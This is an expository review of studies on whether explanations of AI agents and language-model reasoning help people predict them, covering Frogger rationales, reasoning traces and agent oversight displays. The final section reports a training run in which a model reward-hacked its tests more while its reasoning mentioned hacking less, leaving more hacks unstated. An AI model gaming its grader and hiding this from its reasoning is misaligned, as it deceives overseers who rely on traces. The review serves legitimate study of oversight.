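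These explanations were richer because they included uncertainty and cooperation between robots, but they were not longer. In a computer test with nine robots and seven tasks, the new method needed an average of 11 conditions to explain when a task would happen, while the older one needed 54. The older explanations could include conditions irrelevant to the question, and users had to piece together how the robots cooperated. The study is therefore strong evidence for choosing better details, but it doesn't show that people benefit from more of them.

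Some of the gain may also reflect what the explanations left out. A person whose explanation covers only certainties has little chance of answering a question about something that may happen. For at least some questions, people could see the explanation while they answered. That tests whether they can use an explanation, which is easier than building a mental model from several explanations and applying it to a new situation, as Anderson and colleagues' participants had to.

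### Effort and attention

Even useful details take effort to read and understand. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either summaries or detailed accounts of the data used to train AI systems. The interface either showed everything at once or let people reveal more as they went (progressive disclosure).

The detailed accounts took more mental effort, but people preferred them and felt that they understood the systems better. Revealing the detail in steps made people feel that they had learned more but did not effectively reduce the effort. On a project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), Anik writes that people preferred the summaries and that revealing the detail in steps kept the effort close to that of reading summaries. The published abstract contradicts both claims and is the more reliable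 source.

*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports that detailed explanations required moderate effort, rated 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Anik and Bunt were more concerned that people read some parts and overlooked others, perhaps choosing the parts that supported their first impressions. These readers can finish a detailed explanation feeling well informed and still have an incomplete mental model.

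It is hard to tell from this study whether participants understood more. Anik and Bunt asked them to list each system's advantages and disadvantages and checked the answers for accuracy. But a person can make a plausible criticism of a system without understanding it well, and participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

More explanation doesn't always mean more effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people did an optimization task first without explanations and then with them. Among those given explanations as rules, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 on a 100-point scale, and effort from 60.8 to 54.5. An explanation can save people from guessing what a system is doing, but practice may account for some of the reduction if everyone did the task without explanations first.

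The amount of detail in an explanation can matter more than having one at all. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared several levels of explanation for breast cancer care. Concise and visually clear explanations showed the most potential to reduce mental load, while the most detailed level increased mental demand.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that the people observed would "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". The order of a rationale therefore matters as much as its length. For example, the complete-view rationale for moving right begins with the wish to be "more centered" and only afterwards explains that this gives the frog more time to react, so a user who stops early would not learn why being centered helps.

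Hiding detail behind a button creates a related problem, because the designer has to decide in advance what counts as detail. The explanations in *Better Together?* (2024) had three levels, with the more difficult material in the second and third. Some participants found the information that mattered most to them in the third level. Several others answered the study's questions by intuition instead of searching the explanations.

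### Answering a narrower question

Another way to control length is to explain only the choice that puzzles the user, as Winikoff's contrastive explanations do. The method starts with the full explanation and removes every reason that applies equally to the chosen action and the alternative.

Suppose an office robot picks up its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The full explanation for picking up the card has six parts. The robot wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a colleague's card was also available, and Ann was out, so it could not use the coffee machine in her office. It also preferred its own card to a borrowed one, and the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it used its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of these parts remain: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

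Applied to the *Frogger* example, a contrastive explanation would keep the details that separate two possibilities and drop those that fit both. The longer the full explanation, the more this shortens it. In 1,000 randomly generated tests, as full explanations grew beyond 10 parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both the pancake robot and the rescue drone more than people who received full explanations did. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were also less confident in the machine than people who received none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). The length or complexity of the full explanations may not be the only reason. Participants answered whether the machine "did what it should", and someone who learns a machine's reasons may disagree with them. A person who had wrongly imagined a better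 reason could become less confident as their mental model became more accurate. Winikoff asked people how well they understood the machines but did not test whether they could predict the machines' behavior, so the experiment can't distinguish disagreement with the machine's reasons from confusion.

A contrastive explanation also depends on guessing the right alternative. Letting users ask their own questions would avoid the guess, but people don't always know what to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about plans in ordinary language. In a pilot study, people without specialist knowledge struggled to think of questions, asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than the researchers intended. The researchers then added a feature that suggests questions.

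Asking more questions may not help much either. Participants in the *StarCraft II* study chose "why" and "why not" questions from a menu. Among the 30 who received causal explanations, the number of questions they asked had no detectable relationship with how well they predicted the agent (p = 0.33), though with so few people the test could have missed a modest benefit. However, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment with 199 people in which participants understood an algorithm for predicting graduate admissions better with an interactive explanation than with a static one.

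User control can fail to correct a mental model because a user who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for an explanation. A *Frogger* user who believes in the one-row policy will see the frog step forward on clear boards, as expected, and may not ask why until it stops in front of an empty row.

### Why satisfaction and performance diverge

An explanation can improve people's predictions without making them feel better informed. Boggess and colleagues ran a separate study in which 20 people answered questions about summaries of what the robots would do. With the new summaries, they answered 4.25 out of 6 correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for the older ones (p ≤ 0.01). But they rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, and the difference was small.

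Before rating the summaries, participants learned how many answers they had got right, so not knowing their results can't explain their ratings. The researchers suggest that people liked the familiar flowchart layout of the older summaries, which showed each robot's most likely sequence of tasks separately. Leaving out the interactions between robots may have made these summaries more pleasant to read, but it could also mislead people about what the team would do together.

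The *StarCraft II* study found a similar gap. People given the causal explanations predicted the agent's behavior better than people given none, and rated the detail they received as more sufficient. But their ratings of how well they understood the agent were not detectably higher (p = 0.497), so those ratings alone would not have shown the improvement in prediction.

Users' ratings of an explanation and their ability to predict the agent's actions depend on different features of the explanation. Users can judge immediately whether a text is clear, familiar and thorough. How much it helps them predict actions depends on which possibilities it rules out, and they may not find that out until the agent reaches a situation where those possibilities lead to different actions. In *Frogger*, a user could read polished rationales for a hundred clear boards and feel more certain after each one, but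 their mental model would not really be tested until a truck appeared in the second row.

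## Do rationales written by language models help users predict them?

A language model can give reasons for its own behaviour, so it doesn't need a separate generator like the one Ehsan and colleagues built for *Frogger*. It writes text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, its answer depends partly on that trace. A self-explanation requested after the answer can justify it but cannot change it.

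The *Frogger* generator learned from human players and had no access to the agent's scores. A language model uses the same network to produce both its answer and its rationale, so the rationale might contain information about the decision that an outsider would lack. But language models also learn from human writing, and they can produce a plausible reason whether or not it played any part in the answer. Their rationales can also leave out factors that influenced the answer.

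Many users never see the raw reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries instead. Researchers sometimes rewrite traces too. For the experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a model condensed long reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro into three reasons for the decision. The model wrote these after the decision, but it was instructed to write in the first person as if it were still working out what to do, so the result looks like a reasoning trace.

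### Predicting the answer to a changed question

To find out whether a language model's rationale improves a user's mental model, researchers can use the kind of prediction test that Hase and Bansal call counterfactual simulation. Here is how it works with a question from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using invented answers and explanations:

1. The user sees the question "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and the model's answer, "Yes."
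2. The researcher changes the question to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" and the user predicts what the model will answer.
3. The user reads the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again.
4. The researcher puts the changed question to the model and checks both predictions against its answer.

Suppose the explanation is that a cheetah runs faster than cars usually drive in a city. Sports cars are no faster in city traffic, so the user should expect another "yes". If the explanation is instead that a cheetah accelerates faster than a family car, the user should expect a "no", because a sports car accelerates much faster. Both explanations justify the original answer but lead to different predictions about the next one.

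A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is false. Researchers repeat the test with many questions. They compare people's accuracy with and without explanations, because people can often predict correctly just by assuming the model will give the same answer again.

### When people make the predictions

In that study, 28 people took the test with explanations from GPT-4. The study used 50 yes-or-no questions from a collection that includes "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and changed each one in seven ways. A language model rewrote the question for three of these. The other four were more controlled changes inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

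| Change to the question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | "Is this animal a good pet?" now specifies a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a key term | "A car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Change a quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverse an assumption | A question about the king of France now supposes that France has a president | 36% | 40% |
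| Rewriting by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Rewriting by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The abstract describes this as a consistent improvement, but two separate sets of 700 predictions would often differ by that much by chance. Using the same questions with and without explanations makes the comparison more sensitive, but anyone who predicted the model's answer to the same question twice also had a second chance to think.

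People became much more confident in their predictions, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but barely more accurate. Seeing the questions a second time may explain some of the increase in confidence.

People's written reasons suggest that they predicted best when the explanation included a rule that also applied to the changed question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant inferred from this that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school, and used that to predict the answer to the changed question.

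Other explanations did not cover the part of the question that had changed. In one, the model concluded that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The new question changed the conditions, and the participant could not tell what the model would answer. An explanation could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One person read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

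### When another model makes the predictions

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers often ask a second language model to make the predictions. The same study also did this, and its results show why evidence from models should be kept separate from evidence from people. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. These models could also decline to predict, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

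These automated tests therefore provide evidence about how much useful information an explanation contains, but they don't show whether a person would find and use it.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, using 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one pair, two patients differ only in age, and the model predicts heart disease for one but not the other, so a good explanation of the first answer should mention age.

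Five other language models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit of the explanations by Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations) / (1 − accuracy without explanations)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, they add 4 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 0.2, or 20%. A score of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

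Self-explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The same formula gives an NSG of about 5% for the 28 people's predictions about GPT-4. This comparison is rough because the questions and models were different, but it gives no reason to think that people benefit as much as the automated predictors do.

Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers, using only models that had given those answers themselves. The original model's self-explanations were still more useful for predicting it, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a language model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. The *Frogger* rationales came from an outside generator, so a language model's self-explanation may be better evidence about the model than those rationales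 were about the frog.

However, the researchers call between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. Having a model reason for longer helped only to a limited extent. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but usefulness showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

### Asking a model or testing it

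Anderson and colleagues made their saliency maps by changing parts of the input and measuring the effect, and the same method works on language models. It produces a feature attribution, a score for how strongly each part of the input influenced the answer. A program can turn the scores into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Unlike a self-explanation, this explanation comes from an experiment on the model.

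*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers who tested the 28 people, compares the two approaches. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to 1,204 further questions about the same passages. The table gives the lowest and highest gains across the three models in the share of predictions that were exactly correct, in percentage points.

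| Explanation given to GPT-5 mini | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Whether more detail helped depended on what was added. Adding the second and third most influential sentences increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, but adding key words to the top sentence reduced it. The reworded attributions were more fluent than those in the fixed template but much less useful.

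The large advantage of traces over self-explanations may depend on the task. In the study with yes-or-no questions, self-explanations helped the predicting models about as much as traces did. In this study, a trace often covered facts in the passage that also mattered for the next question. One trace included the observation that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which let GPT-5 mini predict that the model would decline to say when that office was founded.

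Much of this information was about the passage rather than the model. Llama 3's traces raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. By this rough comparison, about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3. *Frogger* rationales can likewise help newcomers by teaching them about the game.

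### What people get from reading a trace

Studies in which people read reasoning traces have mostly measured how clear the traces seem, how well people understand them, or whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. None of these is the same as predicting the model's next answer, but a person who can't follow a trace is unlikely to use it for prediction.

Raw reasoning traces are hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, gave 100 people five questions with answers and one of four kinds of text. A quarter read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a quarter read summaries of those traces, and a quarter read explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote afterwards. The rest read verified traces, which a simple algorithm assembled by picking the relevant facts out of the source passage.

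The raw traces scored about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, while every other kind scored above 4.2 on every question. The raw traces were also the most mentally demanding to read, scoring 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries and 2.31 for the verified traces.

People gave the verified traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, the highest score of the four. But those traces came from the algorithm and contained no information about how a language model had reached its answer. This rating has the same weakness as the understandability rating in the *Frogger* study, because people were judging whether the text made sense of the answer. The "predictability" question asked whether people could anticipate the next steps of the text they were reading, which is narrower than a prediction test.

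Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with difficult science and mathematics problems. In 56.5% of cases, people said a raw R1 trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For one-sided explanations defending the answer, the figure was 83.0%, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them.

Better presentation makes a trace easier to understand. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a language model divided R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and summarized each one. Eighteen people used the plain text and two interactive displays of these phases. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters".

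People wrote better summaries of R1's strategy with the displays than with the plain text, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 instead of 1. Their estimates of how much of the trace R1 had spent checking its work were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with the displays and 14.6 with the plain text. The displays showed this share directly, which makes the second result less impressive. But some people did learn about R1's habits. They were surprised by how long it spent rechecking, and one noticed that it had solved the problem by the second phase in all three tasks.

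The displays did not help people judge whether R1's answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the plain text, 17 with one display and 16 with the other. The problems were easy enough for people to solve themselves, so there was almost no room for improvement.

### Easier to use, but no more accurate

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 write its reasoning as separate steps. Each step included its goal, assumptions and result, so a user could check it without rereading the rest. Users could click a step to see which earlier steps it relied on, and could correct a mistake at the step where it occurred.

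Eighty people each checked the model's answers to four mathematical word problems. Two of the answers were wrong. People who used the new format gave it higher ratings than the control group gave ordinary traces, both for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69).

They performed no better, judging 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the control group. Among people who spotted at least one mistake, feedback corrected 36% of the wrong answers with the new format and 60% with ordinary traces. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the abstract mentions neither result.

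The number of people who recognized a mistake may be more revealing than the correction figures. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognized a mistake in either wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 in the control group. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the format helped people find errors. Schröppel thinks the length of the new traces may have cancelled out their benefits. They were about three times as long as ordinary ones because every step had to repeat the information it needed.

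*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, according to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study. A user who treats length as a sign of reliability will have a worse mental model of when to expect mistakes.

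Explanations don't always increase people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation (p = 0.652). People were more confident when the AI's certainty was higher, so they were paying attention to some of the information on the screen.

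Palod and colleagues tested how different rationales affect people's ability to spot mistakes. They gave 125 people eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of the participants to solve, and R1 had answered half of the problems incorrectly.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
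| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who read traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, although the figures for one-sided explanations do show that effect. Only the two-sided explanations noticeably reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, however, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

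People may also judge a model's reasoning by its answer. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning contained errors. Such readers would learn little about how the model goes wrong from reading its reasoning.

### How much of its work should an agent show?

An agent that uses a web browser may take dozens of actions to complete one task, so a full account of its work can be much longer than a trace for a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how much of this account to show users, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which lists its steps, summarizes groups of them and takes screenshots.

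In the first study, people found this record repetitive and missed important mistakes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people correctly judged 39% of the cases in which the agent was wrong. With a short text linked to evidence, they judged 52% correctly, and with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, 65%. The tasks differed between displays, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

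People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because a step in a sensible plan can still be carried out badly. But people also struggled when a display left out the process, and they consulted the full record most often when using the checklist.

The researchers therefore linked the checklist to the full record and compared this design with the original one. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to be meaningful. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation.

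The new design also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old design. The green ticks on the checklist may partly explain this, because a tick appeared even when the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met.

Other studies also favour showing details selectively. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws three principles from earlier research: an expandable overview, traceable steps, and limits on how much people have to see and how often they have to intervene. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people who watched an agent's trace as it worked struggled to pick out the key decisions. The researchers designed cards that name choices the agent made without being asked, such as which formula to use.

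Showing the steps one at a time may also help. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that pauses after each change so people can check it. Fourteen participants said this made its reasoning more visible than an ordinary agent's, and the researchers report that an objective measure of understanding supported these comments. People also trusted the agent more, which is an improvement only if the agent deserves that trust.

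Of these details, an agent's assumptions seem the most useful for predicting its next actions. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington State and that visitors to the aquarium did not. The museum listed all its prices on one page, but visitors to the aquarium's website had to tick a box to get the residents' price. A user who saw both assumptions could work out that the agent tends to take the easiest route through a website, and then predict which price it would choose on the next one.

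## Can a convincing rationale give users a false mental model?

A rationale can make a user's predictions worse if it names a cause that had no effect on the agent. The complete-view *Frogger* rationales carry this risk because their generator received the whole board, while the Q-learning agent needed only the 7 × 7 window around the frog. Ehsan and Riedl expected these rationales to include information the agent was not considering.

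Most users preferred the complete-view rationales, and some assumed the agent's reasoning was as broad as the text. One participant in the preference study by Ehsan and colleagues wrote that this version showed "a more thorough understanding of the entire field of play". Another felt more confident "because it thinks about future steps". The agent can't understand the entire field of play, because it never receives most of it. The comment about future steps is closer to the truth, since Q-values estimate future reward, but the agent bases that estimate only on the nearby squares.

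Human players chose the moves in the videos, which makes it harder to tell whether the rationales gave participants a false mental model. A person playing *Frogger* can see the whole screen, so a participant who thought the frog had considered a distant log may have been right about the player. The same belief would be false if the generator were explaining the Q-learning agent's moves.

### A truck outside the window

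If the agent receives only *w(s)*, the part of the board *s* inside the window, it chooses the action *a* with the highest score *Q(w(s), a)*. Two boards with the same window contents then lead to the same move, even if they differ elsewhere, so nothing outside the window can be the reason for that move.

In an invented example, the frog is about to cross a row of traffic, with a car two squares away and a truck five squares away. The window reaches only three squares in each direction. The frog steps back because of the car, but the complete-view rationale is "I moved back because a truck is coming and I want to let it pass." The user concludes that the frog waits for approaching trucks, even distant ones.

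| Traffic near the frog | User's prediction | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forward | Forward |
| A car two squares away | Back | Back |
| Only a truck five squares away | Forward only after the truck has passed | Forward immediately |

The user is confident in a detailed mental model that is wrong, and can hold it for a long time. If boards with only a distant truck come up one time in 10, the user will still predict 90% of the moves correctly. A user who had read "I moved back because a car was close" could have predicted all of them.

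Checking the rationale against the screen doesn't help, because the truck is there. Users can notice when a rationale mentions an object that isn't on the board, but the screen doesn't show where the agent's window ends.

Nobody has counted how often the complete-view generator mentioned things outside the window. One of its published rationales is about a truck, but Ehsan and colleagues did not publish the truck's position, and it may have been close enough to the frog to be inside the window. The example shows how a false mental model could form, but it doesn't show how many users had one.

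The outcome also depends on the reader. *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady) describes how this applies to explanations of language models. A reader who accepts an unfaithful explanation forms a false mental model. A sceptical reader avoids this but learns nothing true about the language model. Readers can also reject a faithful explanation because it conflicts with what they already believe. For example, a *Frogger* player who can see the whole screen might find it hard to believe that the agent can't.

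### When a plausible reason is good enough

Ehsan and his co-authors have a reasonable reply to the truck example. They never presented rationales as describing how an agent works internally, and they accepted that rationales might need other explanations alongside them where accuracy matters. They also suggested combining the text with visual cues and letting users reject a rationale or ask for a different one.

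This reply is convincing for casual use. If a companion robot playing *Frogger* with someone gives a wrong reason for a harmless move, the error matters very little, and the remark may still make the robot better company.

A more literal explanation can mislead people as well. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of an image classifier. When the explanations made less sense to people, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. A faithful explanation of a strange but reliable method could therefore lead users to believe it works less well than it does.

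This is probably the best argument for rationales that sound human, but it applies only if the agent is reliable. If the agent's method is both strange and bad, a human-sounding rationale hides the strangeness that could have warned users.

The designers' reply is much less convincing when a user is diagnosing a failure, and 46 of 63 participants wanted the complete-view style for that task. Suppose the frog steps forward and is hit by a fast truck from outside the agent's window. A complete-view rationale might be "I moved forward because the truck was far enough away." The user would conclude that the agent had misjudged the truck's speed, and might give it more practice with fast trucks. But the agent had no information about the truck, so it needs a larger window.

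The focused-view rationale "The path in front of me was clear" is less impressive but more useful here, because it might prompt the user to ask why the path seemed clear when a truck was coming.

The 2019 definition of a rationale is also stronger than the reply, because it includes the claim that rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision". A generator without the agent's scores can explain only why a move was sensible, not why the agent chose it.

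### Would a warning or a second explanation help?

The simplest supplement to a rationale is a warning that it may not describe the agent's real reasons. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that warnings are enough. An explanation leaves out too much to list in a warning, and readers have to understand a warning before they can act on it. A warning also rules out conclusions without offering better ones.

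One proposal is to pair each explanation with a second one that corrects its likely misreadings. For instance, an explanation of a person's heart attack risk might identify cholesterol as the largest factor. The reader could wrongly infer that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A second explanation would show that the prediction changes if the person lowers their blood pressure and exercises more.

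The two explanations should overlap a little, so that people can connect them, but not so much that the second is redundant. Xuan and colleagues express the value of adding explanation *Y* to explanation *X* as

information gain = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in *Y* and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount it shares with *X*. They have not yet tested the pairs on users.

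In *Frogger*, a designer could shade the squares that the agent receives as input. A user who read a rationale that mentioned the truck would then see that the truck was outside the shaded area. The shading would contradict the rationale, and the user would have to decide which to believe, unlike in the heart attack example, where both explanations are true and each fills a gap in the other. It would be simpler not to generate the false reason.

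Showing the second explanation only on request would be riskier still, because users who find the rationale convincing have no reason to ask for it. Ehsan and Riedl raised a version of this problem in 2020, when they asked whether explanations should always encourage people to accept an AI system's output or sometimes encourage reasonable scepticism. One of their examples was a system that sets the order in which radiologists review cases, where a mistake could delay an emergency patient's diagnosis.

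### Explanations without content

People can respond to an explanation even when it contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* borrows its method from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let the researcher go first. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a copier.

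In the newer study, 30 people with IT backgrounds used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten received no explanations. Another 10 received empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last 10 received explanations of how the algorithm used the details and how certain it was.

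| Median agreement, from 1 to 5 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I feel that I have understood how it processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations gave people about as strong a sense of understanding the algorithm as the real ones did. They may also have changed what people chose. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people with empty explanations and four with real ones picked it, but nobody without an explanation did.

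The study is small, and its results are only descriptive. If empty explanations had no effect, a gap as large as four against none would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. Planning someone's lunch is also a low-risk task, and people might read more critically before a medical decision.

The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so its "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. The four people who chose salad in the group that saw them did so because of the system's high certainty, which the researchers had invented. Like the complete-view rationales, these explanations were detailed and plausible, and people acted on them without being able to check whether they were true.

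### The illusion of understanding

The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand a complex thing better than they do. The illusion often shrinks when they have to explain how the thing works. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion.

Participants studied a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, coloured to show how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could load more requests or invent their own. They then described how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions and saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

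| Stage | 40 people with a supervisor | 107 people online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.86, so people had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

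Some of the final drop may be an overreaction to a hard test, since even people in the online group with five correct answers tended to lower their ratings. Before that drop, making the predictions did not reduce people's confidence in either group, and describing the model reduced it significantly only in the supervised group, whose members spent longer on their descriptions. Most of the online group noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw their results.

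A person reading an agent's rationales normally gets no such results. The agent's next moves could serve as feedback, but only if the user predicts them and notices when those predictions are wrong. The loan explanations were calculated from the model's behaviour, and people still generalized badly from individual cases. If a rationale is unfaithful, the reason it gives for an individual case may also be false.

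Designers can cause this kind of harm without intending or anticipating it. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, call such effects explainability pitfalls, to distinguish them from dark patterns, which are deliberate tricks. Their main example is the unwarranted faith that people placed in a robot's unlabelled numbers. They point out that a pitfall can become a dark pattern if someone deliberately exploits it. A company that knew users preferred complete-view rationales could use such rationales to make a limited agent seem far-sighted.

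To reduce the risk, they recommend explanations that make people stop and think, for instance by including a question about what would happen in a slightly different situation. A *Frogger* interface could display the question, "Would the frog still have moved back without the truck?" A user who believed the rationale would answer no. The interface would then have to remove the truck and show the agent making the same move, because the question alone would not expose the mistake.

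### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

The truck example involves a cause that the agent never considered. A language model's reasoning trace can have the opposite fault, leaving out something that did drive the model's behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. A coding model might, for instance, make a program pass its tests without fixing the underlying bug.

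In a small training run, penalizing such shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour was improving while it was getting worse. They would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

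Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 20% of the model's answers are hacks and that it never mentions hacking in an honest answer. With the silent share at 11.2%, the probability that an answer is a hack when its trace doesn't mention one is

(0.2 × 0.112) / (0.2 × 0.112 + 0.8) = 2.7%

With the silent share at 36.4%, the same calculation gives 8.3%. A trace with no sign of hacking is still somewhat reassuring, since it lowers the probability from 20%, but the remaining risk is three times as high as in the previous calculation.

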